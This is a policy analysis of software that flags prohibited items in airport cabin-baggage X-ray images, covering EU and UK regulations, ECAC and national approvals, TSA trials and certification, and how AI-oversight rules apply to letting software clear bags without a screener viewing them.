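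Screeners have less time for cabin bags than for hold bags, because a passenger is waiting for the cabin bag, while a suitcase can keep moving along a belt as the screener thinks. Smiths Detection's *Transitioning to 3D imaging in security screening* says that screeners have 12 seconds per bag on average. Alarm-only viewing would give them more time per image, so the difference matters less than it first appears. In the earlier example, a screener who viewed only alarms received 57 images an hour from one lane. At the 20 seconds planned for hold baggage, those would take 19 minutes.

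The delay caused by a search is a bigger obstacle, and it means airports cannot simply copy the alarm rates accepted for hold baggage. The passenger is there to open the bag and explain what is in it, but they and the people behind them have to wait. If each passenger had three trays, and each tray had the 14.5% chance of a search that Merzbacher estimated, 37% of passengers (1 − 0.855³) would face at least one search. In Dorton's simulated checkpoint, throughput began to fall when the search rate rose above 15%.

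### Whether the precedents count as proof

Hold baggage shows that automatic clearing can run on a very large scale. Airports have worked out how to track each bag, what to do when a decision is missing and how to pool alarms in one room. Supporters of automatic clearing can also argue that it is inconsistent to insist that a person check every backpack for knives when authorities already let software clear suitcases, where a missed bomb could destroy an aircraft.

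That argument assumes that the software is about equally good at both tasks, and that authorities accepted the risk in suitcases because detection was good, not because viewing hundreds of millions of images was impractical. The authorities also gave up the chance that a screener would recognise a complete bomb when the EDS had missed its charge.

Years without an attack would not show how well the arrangement detects threats. If nobody tries to check in a bomb, software that finds half of all bombs has the same record as software that finds 99%. Judging detection requires tests, and the public information about them is mixed.

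Certification covers only part of the system. Martz and Crawford describe American tests that required an EDS to exceed a minimum detection rate for each category of explosive and a higher minimum on average, while staying below a maximum false alarm rate. The test bags differed from real luggage because they contained no fragile, perishable or valuable items, and the tests left out the people at Levels 2 and 3. As of 2009, a committee studying the technology had heard no evidence that scanners detected as much at airports as they had in certification.

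Body scanners had a similar gap in test data. TSA required airports to run regular drills with dummy bombs, but almost half of the airports with body scanners reported no results from drills on the scanners between March 2011 and February 2013. About four-fifths of passenger-screening drills used metal detectors instead. TSA officials could not say which office was supposed to enforce the requirement. GAO recommended that TSA measure how well the scanner and its officers perform together before buying the next generation, and TSA agreed.

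Equipment can also deteriorate after it passes testing. According to HSToday, the Department of Homeland Security tested samples of trace detectors and bottled liquid scanners at airports in 2015 and 2016 and found that some no longer met the detection requirements. Officers use trace detectors to resolve alarms on suitcases and, in some cases, on passengers. In 2020, TSA began requiring reviews of equipment in use.

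Cabin baggage could eventually supply better evidence than either precedent, at least for weapons. Bombs are very rare in hold baggage, but passengers do forget knives in their backpacks, so searches after explosives alarms would reveal some of the knives that the APID software missed.

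## What European rules allow

European law allowed software to clear cabin bags years before airports had APID software. Under the European Commission's 2015 rules, a screener had to view each image from an X-ray machine or EDS unless "auto clear software" analysed it. Staff had to resolve every alarm from either type of machine to the screener's satisfaction.

Read literally, the published rules on cabin baggage allowed an airport to use automatic clearing with a conventional X-ray machine and to let screeners cancel explosives alarms based on the image. The rules did not specify what the software had to detect, although a restricted decision that accompanies them may have done so.

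The Commission rewrote these rules in March 2023, with effect from 1 April. The new version gives airports less freedom than the 2015 wording, even though it adds APID software to the permitted screening methods.

### Who views the image and who resolves the alarm

Two points in the European Commission's 2023 regulation determine most of what an airport may do. One of them, point 4.1.2.5, requires a screener to view every image if the airport uses conventional X-ray equipment. If the airport uses an EDS, either a screener must view each image or APID software must analyse it. An airport therefore needs both an EDS and APID software before it can release a bag whose image no screener has viewed.

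Point 4.1.2.6 treats alarms for weapons and explosives differently. Staff must resolve an APID alarm to the screener's satisfaction, to "reasonably ensure" that no prohibited article gets through. The rule doesn't specify how, so a screener who recognises a metal pen can cancel the alarm from the image, and one who is unsure can have the bag opened.

After an EDS alarm, staff have to screen the bag again with an additional method, such as a hand search or trace detection. A longer look at the same image would hardly count. The rule also covers alarms for objects too dense for the EDS to examine, so a screener who is sure that the dense object is a camera lens still has to send the bag for the additional screening.

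The one exception is EDS that the airport installed before 1 July 2023 and uses without APID software. A screener may resolve its explosives alarms on screen, and staff need a second method only when they cannot tell what an object is.

Applied to the five arrangements described earlier, the two points give these results:

| Arrangement | Permitted? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided viewing | Yes | With an EDS installed since July 2023, explosives alarms need a second screening method |
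| Operator assist | Yes, with an EDS | The screener may cancel APID alarms but not explosives alarms |
| Alarm-only viewing, all alarms resolved on screen | No | Explosives alarms need a second screening method |
| Automatic clearing with direct search | Yes, with an EDS and APID software | The second method has to suit the alarm |
| Mixed routing | Yes, with an EDS and APID software | The screener may cancel APID alarms but not explosives alarms |

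The alarm-only viewing that European suppliers advertise is lawful only as mixed routing or something stricter. The rule on explosives alarms matches what Huegli and colleagues recommended. The rule on APID alarms depends on screeners seldom cancelling a correct knife alarm, and none of the experiments with an EDS measured how often they do.

An airport that uses trace swabs as the second method for resolving most explosives alarms would discover fewer of the weapons that its APID software misses. If the EDS raises an alarm on a laptop with a knife underneath it, a hand search would probably reveal the knife, but a swab could resolve the alarm without anyone finding the knife.

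The regulation also allows the bags of airport staff to go through an EDS with APID software, with the same rules on alarms as for passengers.

### What the exception means for older scanners

An airport with an older EDS loses the exception as soon as it adds APID software, even if screeners still view every image. The effect on workload can be large. The next table uses the same small airport with 450 trays an hour and the same assumptions about screeners and false alarms (8% of trays for the EDS and 5% for the APID software).

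| Equipment and arrangement | Searches per hour |
|---|---|
| EDS from before July 2023, no APID software, screener views every image | 16 |
| Newer EDS, no APID software, screener views every image | 48 |
| Any EDS with APID software, operator assist | 50 |
| Any EDS with APID software, mixed routing | 38 |

At the airport with a newer EDS, adding APID software hardly changes the number of searches under operator assist and reduces it under mixed routing. At the airport with an older EDS, the number triples under operator assist and more than doubles under mixed routing. These figures use invented alarm rates, and a swab takes less time than a full search, but the direction of the effect follows from the rule.

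This gives airports with older scanners a reason to avoid operator assist. It would bring them the extra searches without saving any viewing time, whereas mixed routing at least frees most of their screeners from viewing. This makes the more cautious way of introducing APID software less attractive to these airports, which the Commission may not have intended.

There is still a good argument for the rule. The exception spares airports with older equipment a sudden increase in searches, but it leaves screeners making the decision they made worst in the experiments. Ending the exception when an airport changes its system is reasonable, because the airport has to rewrite its procedures then anyway.

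### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Amendments in 2025 and 2026 did not change the points on viewing and alarms, but some of their changes affect airports that let software clear bags.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) changed how authorities certify screeners. Since 1 January 2026, anyone who operates X-ray or EDS equipment has had to pass a standardised image interpretation test for initial certification and each recertification. The images must vary in difficulty and cover every category of prohibited article relevant to the person's job. This should help screeners who see only alarms stay able to search a complete image. However, an authority might interpret "relevant" to mean that a person who only resolves APID alarms needs a narrower test.

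The same amendment requires a test of each piece of security equipment when an airport installs it, then routine tests frequent enough to reveal a fault or a loss of detection reasonably promptly. This frequency requirement is probably the amendment's most useful provision for software that clears bags, because ordinary operation reveals few of the software's misses.

Whether the sentence applies to APID software is less certain, because it refers to "equipment", while the list of products that need EU approval refers to "security equipment and software" and names APID software. An authority could treat the software as part of the scanner and require test bags with knives, or it could accept a routine test for explosives alone.

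The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) made no comparably important change to cabin baggage screening. It set new dates for hold baggage scanners and adjusted the procedure for approving equipment that a member state has tested itself.

### Three standards, of which one is in use

The 2023 regulation provides for three APID standards and sets their requirements in an implementing decision, C(2015) 8005, whose details are restricted. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2008), the basic law on aviation security, the Commission generally publishes measures that directly affect passengers, but detailed screening measures are classified if they contain sensitive security information.

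Very little is public about how the three standards differ. The form suppliers use to request a test (ECAC, 2023) offers only Standard 1, in versions labelled C1, C2 and C3. These labels correspond to the standards for cabin EDS equipment, not to the three standards above. Passengers have to take large electronics and liquids out of their bags under C1, only liquids under C2, and neither under C3.

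APID Standards 2 and 3 may be more demanding, as higher-numbered standards are for hold baggage scanners. For those scanners, the 2026 amendment requires Standard 3 if they were installed before September 2022, Standard 3.1 if installed from then up to August 2027, and Standard 3.2 if installed later. A higher APID standard could cover more kinds of item, require a higher hit rate or permit fewer false alarms, but choosing between these possibilities would be guesswork. The published APID rules also set no dates by which airports would need a higher standard.

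The public rules do not settle whether Standard 1 is enough for software to clear bags without a screener seeing the images. The clause that allows "APID software" to analyse images in place of a screener names no standard. The regulation also makes cabin baggage screening subject to the restricted decision, which could require a higher standard for this use or attach other conditions.

Suppliers act as though Standard 1 is enough for alarm-only viewing. SeeTrue markets its Standard 1 algorithm for this use on scanners that meet C3, and Passenger Terminal Today described the approval of Smiths Detection's Standard 1 product as covering alarm-only workflows. A supplier would take a considerable commercial risk by advertising a use that the restricted rules forbid. These claims are therefore fairly good evidence that the rules permit alarm-only viewing in at least some circumstances, but they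 are not evidence of how many weapons a Standard 1 product misses.

### ECAC tests and national authorities approve

ECAC brings together national aviation authorities from the EU and other European countries. According to ECAC, its Common Evaluation Process gives these authorities reliable information on how equipment performs in laboratory tests. The programme began preparing to test APID software in early 2023. ECAC's *CEP implements testing of APIDS and EVD* (2023) names five test centres for this software, two in Germany and one each in the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom.

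The supplier first submits an exact configuration: the scanner model, every hardware and software version, the trays and a concept of operations, which the supplier writes itself. A test centre tests the complete working system according to that concept, and ECAC's management group reviews the result. If the configuration meets the standard, ECAC adds it to the public list.

After a change, the supplier may not need to repeat all the testing. On the request form, it can choose a simulator re-test if only the detection software has changed, or a configuration change procedure for modifications it believes do not affect detection.

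Since January 2020, the Commission has required equipment to go through the ECAC process before it can be approved. A configuration that passes is automatically eligible for a marking called the EU Stamp. Airports may install APID software only if it has the stamp or the stamp is pending, with some exceptions for national approvals.

ECAC says that its evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, and that each country's authority is responsible for both. Suppliers and the trade press nevertheless speak of "ECAC certification". The distinction matters because a test centre can measure how many test knives the software finds in a given set of bags, but it does not decide whether the remaining bags can go without human review. That depends on the threat, the airport's staff and what else the authority requires.

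The list ECAC published on 28 July 2026 contains software from two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, both at Standard 1. It gives only a title for SeeTrue's concept of operations and only a number for Smiths Detection's. The list therefore does not show whether either product passed as a system for alarm-only viewing, and readers have to rely on the suppliers' announcements.

The number of approved configurations on the list can grow quickly. In April, ECAC's entry for Smiths Detection had one scanner model, one algorithm version and three tray part numbers. By the end of July it had two models, two algorithm versions and six tray part numbers. An airport that reads "Smiths Detection, Standard 1" in a brochure still has to check its own scanner model, algorithm version and tray part numbers against the entry.

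### Approvals in the Netherlands and Germany

National authorities did not wait for the ECAC list. The Netherlands had approved two products and Germany one before the first APID entry appeared.

| Date | Body | Product | Requirements or scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dutch counter-terrorism coordinator (NCTV) | Smiths Detection | Standard 1 and additional Dutch requirements |
| April 2025 | NCTV | SeeTrue on the Analogic ConneCT scanner | EU and Dutch requirements |
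| November 2025 | German Federal Police Technology Centre | Smiths Detection on the HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX scanner | Standard 1 and additional German requirements |
| January 2026 | ECAC (test result) | SeeTrue on Analogic and Rapiscan scanners | Standard 1 |
| April 2026 | ECAC (test result) | Smiths Detection on the HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX | Standard 1 |

The dates given for the national approvals are when suppliers or the trade press reported them. Passenger Terminal Today's *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection's automated detection algorithm* reports that the Dutch research organisation TNO carried out the tests for the first approval. SeeTrue (2025) announced that TNO also tested its software. TNO and the German Federal Police Technology Centre are two of ECAC's five test centres for APID software. A national test and an ECAC test may therefore involve the same laboratory, which would make their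 results less independent than a list of approvals suggests.

Neither the Netherlands nor Germany has published its additional requirements, which could cover more types of weapon, a higher hit rate or limits on how airports use the software. Both authorities apparently wanted more than Standard 1 before approving the product, so a country that accepts the ECAC result alone would be requiring less than they did.

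EU Regulation 300/2008 allows member states to apply stricter measures than the common rules if the measures are based on a risk assessment and proportionate to the risk. Member states must inform the Commission of these measures as soon as possible. A country could therefore require a screener to view every image, even though the common rules allow APID software to analyse it instead.

The first approvals seem to have stopped short of alarm-only viewing. Airports International described the 2024 approval as a step in the journey towards it, and Smiths Detection called the German approval "a clear step toward the ambition" of alarm-only viewing. Dharma (2025), in *German FPTC approves iCMORE APIDS for use at airport security checkpoints*, adds that Smiths Detection would help airports to align software versions and deploy the system within the approved scope. A supplier with permission for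 alarm-only viewing would surely have announced it, as happened after the ECAC result in April 2026.

Approving a product does not determine how a particular checkpoint uses it. Each airport has to maintain a security programme that describes its methods and procedures and how it checks that staff follow them. It submits this programme to the national authority, which can intervene. An airport that switches from operator assist to mixed routing with the same software changes who releases most of its bags, so the authority should examine that change even if it approved the software long before.

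### Airports that use the software

Frankfurt is the best documented European case. Passenger Terminal Today reports that the software runs in all the airport's terminals. The airport first tested it in a trial that the European Union made possible. According to Airport Industry-News' *Fraport deploys AI item detection systems at Frankfurt Airport*, Fraport, the Federal Police and the Interior Ministry then worked together on the certification.

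Kerstin Kohlmetz, who heads the Federal Police office at the airport, says in Future Travel Experience's *Fraport deploys intelligent AI-powered technology for monitoring at aviation security checkpoints* (2026) that several months of joint testing during normal operation played an important role in the approval. This is encouraging, because a trial at a working checkpoint includes real luggage and real staff, unlike the American certification tests for hold baggage scanners. However, neither the police nor Fraport has released results, and a trial with passengers' own bags can measure false alarms much more easily than misses.

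It is unclear whether screeners in Frankfurt still view every image. The German certificate was less than three months old when Fraport announced the deployment, and the supplier had presented alarm-only viewing as a future aim, so operator assist, in which screeners view every image, seems more likely. Either way, staff must use a second method to screen any bag that triggers an explosives alarm, because the exception for older scanners ends once an airport uses APID software.

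The clearest claim about alarm-only viewing in operation comes from SeeTrue's January 2026 announcement, in which chief executive Assaf Frenkel said that airports already using the certified algorithm this way had seen "immediate gains in throughput and operational efficiency". He did not name the airports or their countries, or quantify the gains. SeeTrue also sells to airports outside Europe, so the statement does not establish that any European airport releases cabin bags without anyone viewing their images. Frenkel's claim may well be true, but no named airport had confirmed it in the public record described here.

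Airports have a legitimate reason for secrecy, since an attacker might prefer a checkpoint where nobody views most images. But researchers cannot compare miss rates before and after a change if they don't know where it took place, and other authorities have to rely on what their colleagues tell them in confidence.

### What the AI Act adds

The main duties in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, concern AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Most of these duties do not apply directly to aviation security equipment, which already has its own approval law. Instead, Article 102 of the Act amends Regulation 300/2008 to require the Commission to take into account the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2, of the Act when it adopts detailed rules on the specification, approval or use of security equipment that involves AI.

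The sentence instructs the Commission to take requirements into account, which is less than applying them in full, and creates no direct duty for an airport or a supplier. The clauses on APID software predate it, so it matters mainly for the next revision. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the sentence remains in the version of Regulation 300/2008 consolidated to 2 August.

The requirements in Section 2 include human oversight. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They should be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output.

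A strict reading would rule out automatic clearing, because nobody can override a decision to release a bag if they never see the image and the passenger has the bag back within seconds. On this view, oversight that covers only alarms misses the software's more dangerous decisions, which are those to clear a bag.

A looser reading applies oversight to the system as a whole. Staff would monitor alarm rates, run test bags and stop the system from clearing bags if detection fell. This reading fits the text better, because Article 14 ties the necessary measures to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The article requires human confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule would be largely unnecessary if the article already required a person to check every output of every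 high-risk system.

Even the looser reading would require more of airports than the 2023 clauses do. Airports would need to test the software regularly with weapons in bags to notice a malfunction, and they would need enough practised screeners to view every image if they stopped the software from clearing bags. It is doubtful whether oversight would count as effective if an airport had to close lanes to switch the software off. The Commission could settle the matter by adding minimum test frequencies and a staffing plan for viewing every image to the approval conditions.

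### The United Kingdom's separate rules

The United Kingdom kept a copy of the EU's aviation security rules when it left, and has amended that copy separately since. The published British version of the European Commission's 2015 regulation, with changes listed up to August 2026, has never included the EU's 2023 clauses on APID software.

It also no longer contains the older rule on auto clear software. *Amendment of Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, a schedule to British regulations of 2022, removed the entire chapter on passengers and cabin baggage, including the requirement to view or analyse each image, the rule on resolving alarms and the 20-minute limit on viewing. The government can still set requirements for cabin baggage at British airports through security directions under the Aviation Security Act 1982.

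The British rules are less transparent to an outsider than EU law. Anyone can read in the EU regulation that APID software may replace a screener's review of an image, and that a screener may not cancel an explosives alarm when such software is in use. The retained British regulation no longer covers either point.

The British and EU systems remain close in testing. The United Kingdom is one of six countries that contribute to ECAC's evaluation process, and its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory is one of the centres for APID software. A product could therefore pass in a British laboratory, appear on the ECAC list and receive EU approval, while the British authorities decide separately whether to allow it at Heathrow. They have acted independently before, recertifying a C3 scanner for larger liquid containers three months before the EU did.

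## What the United States and international bodies have considered

TSA sets the American screening rules, certifies and buys the scanners, and runs most checkpoints, roles that Europe divides among the Commission, test centres, national authorities and airports. TSA could therefore let software clear cabin bags largely by rewriting its own operating procedures, which it does not publish. Its public documents show that it has planned alarm-only viewing since at least 2023, but they do not show that any checkpoint normally works this way.

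### The plan to view fewer images

An early trial in Las Vegas used operator assist. Airport Improvement reports that the science directorate of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, paid the manufacturer Leidos to develop APID software for its CT scanner. TSA then studied the software at the airport for two weeks. Officers still viewed every image, and the software provided a second check. The directorate's programme manager already wanted the software to also separate harmless bags from suspicious ones, so that officers would spend much less time on images.

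According to Melissa Conley, a TSA executive director quoted in AFCEA's *Marrying Algorithms for Travel Safety*, TSA would combine algorithms for explosives and for prohibited items "so that we don't have to be looking at every single bag". European law requires the same combination before software may replace a screener's view of the image.

By August 2023, TSA's *Capital Investment Plan FY 2024–FY 2028* (2023) included alarm-only viewing, which TSA calls "Image on Alarm Only", as a planned concept of operations. According to the plan, TSA had piloted prohibited item algorithms, certified between January and March 2023, to move towards this.

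David Pekoske, then head of TSA, described the idea to Congress in April 2024. Government Executive's *TSA looks to AI to enhance x-ray screenings of travelers' luggage* quotes him as saying that officers "won't view quite so many images" and will focus more on those the technology has marked. He called the software "a machine assist", but officers can view fewer images only if it releases some bags without their review, which goes beyond operator assist.

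His main reason was fatigue. CDO Magazine's *TSA to Use AI to Detect Prohibited Items at US Airports* reports that he estimated officers would review well over six million images on the busiest summer days, and that he called constant review very tiring. The studies of time on task only partly support him, because detection fell over a session mainly when images arrived quickly. He also expects officers to judge alarms better when they see fewer images, which is plausible, but none of the experiments described earlier tested it.

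The possible saving in labour is easier to estimate. TSA screened 2.1 billion carry-on bags in 2025, according to congressional testimony by Nguyen McNeill (2026), then the agency's leader. At seven seconds each, viewing them all takes about 4.1 million hours. If officers viewed only the 12.6% with an alarm in the earlier example, at 15 seconds each, they would need about 1.1 million hours. The difference of 3 million hours equals roughly 1,500 full-time jobs, compared with the 57,600 or so that TSA planned for in 2024. The saving could be larger, because an officer posted at each lane also spends time waiting for images, but TSA would have to pool images from several lanes to save that time.

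### What American firearm figures imply

TSA's figures also show how rare weapons are in practice. Officers stopped 6,542 firearms in 2022, according to Gould and Wilson. The investment plan puts the volume at 4.8 million carry-on items a day, or about 1.75 billion a year. If all the firearms were in carry-on items, officers found one for about every 268,000 items. If software had a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, about one in 15,000 of its alarms would be for a firearm. Some of the remaining alarms would correctly flag other prohibited items.

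If software had cleared bags automatically and missed 5% of those 6,542 firearms, about 330 that officers found would have passed through the checkpoint, unless something else in the bag had set off an alarm. The software might miss fewer of these guns, since officers probably find the easy ones. It would also find some guns that officers miss. TSA does not publish how many those are, so nobody outside the agency can weigh the extra finds against the misses.

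Any change would be slow. In October 2023, TSA had 781 of the 2,263 CT scanners it wanted for checkpoints, and Gould and Wilson expected the last one to arrive around 2042 at the funding levels of the time. Unless funding has improved a great deal, officers at many lanes will keep viewing flat images for years. TSA will therefore need people who can search a complete image even if it adopts alarm-only viewing elsewhere.

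### What TSA certification establishes

Two suppliers announced TSA certifications for prohibited item software in the summer of 2026. In July, SeeTrue said its software was the first AI product certified for use with the Analogic ConneCT scanner. This is a narrower claim than being the first certified in the United States, and TSA's plan mentions algorithms certified three years earlier.

In August, Smiths Detection announced a "Level 2AB" certification. The company describes it as a certification for prohibited item software, but also says it confirms that the software meets TSA's "most rigorous explosive detection standard". Level 2AB may cover explosives and weapons together, which would fit Conley's plan, but this is a guess based on a supplier's wording. TSA does not appear to have published a definition of Level 2AB or said whether software at this level may clear bags.

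Other documents suggest that certification measures detection, and that how the software is used is decided separately. GAO explained in 2019 that a TSA detection standard specifies the items equipment must detect, a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate. All three could be the same whether the software assists an officer or clears bags alone.

In a certification letter for a Smiths Detection scanner, Quinones, a TSA systems engineer, wrote that the new model had met the same detection requirements as an earlier one that TSA had certified at Level 1. The letter covers the model as tested, with one named software version. Smiths Detection (2021) said the earlier certification had also allowed the earlier scanner to run with fewer false alarms.

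If this reading is right, an outsider can learn less from an American certificate than from an entry on the European list, which at least names or numbers a concept of operations. Smiths Detection writes that its software identifies the images "requiring operator attention", and SeeTrue writes that its software presents results on the operator's display. It is unclear from either description who looks at the bags the software does not flag.

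Certification also shows only how the software performed on the day of the test. GAO testified at the same hearing as Gould and Wilson that TSA officers regularly calibrate equipment, but that calibration shows only that a machine is minimally operational. A scanner could therefore pass calibration even if its software has trouble detecting a new kind of folding knife. To catch this, the reviews that TSA now requires of equipment in use would have to include weapons in realistic bags.

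### Trials and installations in 2026

The clearest American test of alarm-only viewing took place at Nashville. According to SeeTrue, TSA and a DHS laboratory used its software there in a "field operational assessment" in which officers saw an image only after an alarm. DHS had selected the software for laboratory evaluation in May 2023, and it went through that evaluation and a demonstration in Las Vegas before the Nashville assessment. The roughly three years between selection and this assessment suggest that TSA has not rushed.

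The announcement gives no results and does not say whether a second officer viewed the bags that triggered no alarm. Such a check would have let TSA count some of the software's misses without letting the items through. Even with that check, a short trial would have needed test bags to give a useful estimate of how often the software finds guns. At one firearm per 268,000 items, a lane that screens 450 items an hour for 16 hours a day would screen one about every 37 days.

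SeeTrue also reports that its software has been installed for regular security operations. It says the software ran first on TSA PreCheck lanes at Indianapolis airport during the Indianapolis 500 motor race, then on PreCheck lanes at other airports serving host cities of the football World Cup, before the tournament began on 11 June. The company does not name those airports. It also does not say when the software was certified, so it is unclear whether this happened before those lanes began using it.

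| Step | Whose account | Did officers view every image? |
|---|---|---|
| Study of Leidos software in Las Vegas | Trade press | Yes |
| SeeTrue on PreCheck lanes, from May 2026 | Supplier | Not stated |
| SeeTrue at Nashville, announced in June 2026 | Supplier | No, only those with an alarm |
| SeeTrue's certification, announced in July 2026 | Supplier | Not stated |
| Smiths Detection's Level 2AB certification, August 2026 | Supplier | Not stated |

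PreCheck is a sensible place to start because TSA has already vetted the passengers. Vetting should make a planned attack less likely, but a vetted passenger can forget a pistol in a backpack as easily as anyone else. Results from PreCheck lanes may also not apply to standard lanes if passengers there pack differently.

ITPro's *TSA greenlights trials for Pangiam's AI-based baggage screening solution in Arlington* reports an earlier agreement to test carry-on bag software from another supplier, Pangiam.

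TSA's leadership has changed since Pekoske's statement. International Airport Review reports that Administrator David Cummins issued a new strategy in August 2026 whose first goal is to modernise checkpoints. Its priorities include expanding PreCheck and simplifying how the agency buys technology. Both could speed up the use of APID software, but neither is a decision about who views the images.

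### Resolving alarms, remote viewing and passenger risk

TSA uses the term "alarm resolution" for everything an officer does to find out whether a prohibited item caused an alarm. Some of TSA's research concerns the search table. Gould and Wilson told Congress that TSA wanted to replace its bottled liquid scanners with equipment that identifies a much wider range of dangerous materials inside containers. The investment plan set aside $267 million for alarm resolution over five years, compared with about $1 billion for screening carry-on items.

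Such equipment could identify materials that officers cannot judge from an image, and it could also reduce the officer time needed for direct search. At the small airport in the earlier example, sending every alarm to search kept 3.3 officers busy. If new equipment cut the time for an explosives alarm from 3.5 minutes to one, about 1.8 officers would be busy. Most of their remaining work would come from weapon alarms, for which an officer still has to open the bag.

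The plan also describes trials at airports in Atlanta, Miami, Newark and Houston in which officers view images away from the lane or from another lane. TSA hopes this will make better use of staff and reduce the mental load on officers at the checkpoint. Because pooling officers across lanes saves some labour by itself, TSA would need to report its effect separately from the software's.

A third idea in the plan is to connect scanners to information about each passenger's risk. This would allow an arrangement beyond the five described earlier, in which software clears the bags of vetted passengers and officers view every image from everyone else. Officers would focus on the bags most likely to belong to an attacker. The arrangement would do little to catch weapons that passengers forgot they had packed, and any error in the vetting would remove two safeguards at once, because the same passenger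 would get lighter screening and no officer would review the bag.

### Federal rules on high-impact AI

American agencies must also follow general rules on their own use of AI. The Biden administration's rules required them to assess impacts, test under real conditions and obtain an independent evaluation before deploying AI that could affect safety or rights. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that DHS counted the automated identification of suspected contraband in suitcases as AI that affects safety.

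In April 2025, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 replaced the two categories with one, "high-impact" AI. The core of the definition, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), is that a use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material or similarly significant effects. Effects on safety count as well as effects on rights.

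For such uses, the memorandum requires agencies to test the system before deployment, assess its impact, continue monitoring it and train the people who operate it. It also requires human oversight suited to the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits the risk of significant harm, but it does not require a person to confirm every output. TSA could therefore argue that it meets the oversight requirement by monitoring the software and keeping enough practised officers to return to full viewing. This argument would resemble the looser reading of the EU's AI Act.

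Whether APID software meets the high-impact definition may depend on how officers use it. Under operator assist, DHS could say that the officer's own search of the image is the principal basis for releasing a bag. Under alarm-only viewing, the absence of an alarm is the only basis for releasing an unmarked bag. The same software could therefore become high-impact when TSA changes its procedures, so a classification made during an operator-assist trial should not automatically carry over to alarm-only viewing.

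A January 2025 copy of DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists 19 uses at TSA. DHS itself decides whether each use is high-impact. For the later 2025 inventory, its chief AI officer made that decision and gave a justification, according to the independent site DHS AI Explorer. Readers can check the entry for carry-on bag software to see how DHS classifies it and whether the justification assumes that an officer views every image.

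The assumption deserves checking because DHS has interpreted such categories narrowly before. FedScoop reports that DHS relied heavily in its 2025 inventory on a process for exempting systems that the rules presume to be high-impact. Just Security criticised an earlier inventory for excluding some systems from the rights-impacting category because a person reviews their output, even though people often defer to automated results.

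In baggage screening, screeners deferring to the software is the smaller concern, since those in the experiments overruled explosives alarms too often. If DHS cited human review of alarms to justify a lower classification, it would be relying on a safeguard that does not cover bags the software releases.

### Advice to American airports

PARAS 0064, a 2026 guidebook by Holden and colleagues, is for airport operators, who do not run TSA's checkpoints. Operators can use APID software for other purposes, such as screening airport workers, but they must then decide for themselves how much human review to keep.

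To address AI risks, the guidebook recommends measures including "human-in-the-loop oversight", regular audits, holding suppliers to account and following international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI systems. It lists automation bias as a risk. Its five deployment phases run from setting up governance and choosing a supplier, through testing and preparing staff, to maintaining performance afterwards.

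This is sound general advice, and audits matter most where software clears bags. But since "human in the loop" can describe very different arrangements, an airport that follows the advice should write down separately who reviews alarms, who reviews bags that raise no alarm, and how often staff send test items through.

In their guidebook, Holden and colleagues stress that no single method suits every airport. Nine of the sixteen airports and other organisations they approached contributed, so the guidebook draws on a fairly small group. The opinions in it are their own and not necessarily those of the Federal Aviation Administration.

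### International standards and the American proposal

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets minimum security standards in Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention. States must ensure that passengers and their cabin baggage are screened before boarding. The annex defines screening as the use of technical or other means to detect weapons, explosives and other dangerous items. This definition does not require a person to look at each image. Under the public text, each state can choose between operator assist and automatic clearing, but ICAO's more detailed security manual is restricted.

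The United States presented its approach to other governments in June 2026, at an ICAO meeting for North America, Central America and the Caribbean. Its working paper, *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ICAO, 2026), expresses the U.S. position, not ICAO policy. It says APID software and fewer false alarms will allow officers "to focus on alarmed bags". It also promises human oversight for complex or ambiguous situations and says AI tools should support, not replace, officers' expertise.

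These commitments allow software to clear bags automatically, even though they sound like a promise to keep a person involved. When human oversight is reserved for difficult cases, it depends on the software to identify them. If the software misses a knife and raises no alarm, it does not classify the bag as ambiguous, and the bag can be cleared without human review.

In the paper, the United States asked the other governments to consider using synthetic images to train and test software. TSA is testing a system that generates images of bags containing various test objects, because real images of threats are scarce. Images based on the physics of X-rays would let a laboratory place the same knife in hundreds of positions and repeat the test exactly, which is hard to do with real bags.

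The approach also risks teaching software to recognise how an image was made instead of the weapon in it, as CASRA described. TSA and DHS are developing a strategy that includes checking whether algorithms respond to the threat and not to irrelevant details. That check would be most convincing if it used real scans of packed bags.

Canada, which belongs to the same ICAO region, is planning an APID trial that could provide a useful comparison. If screeners and software judged the same test bags separately, and the screening authority published hit rates by item type, the results would help other governments more than another certificate would.
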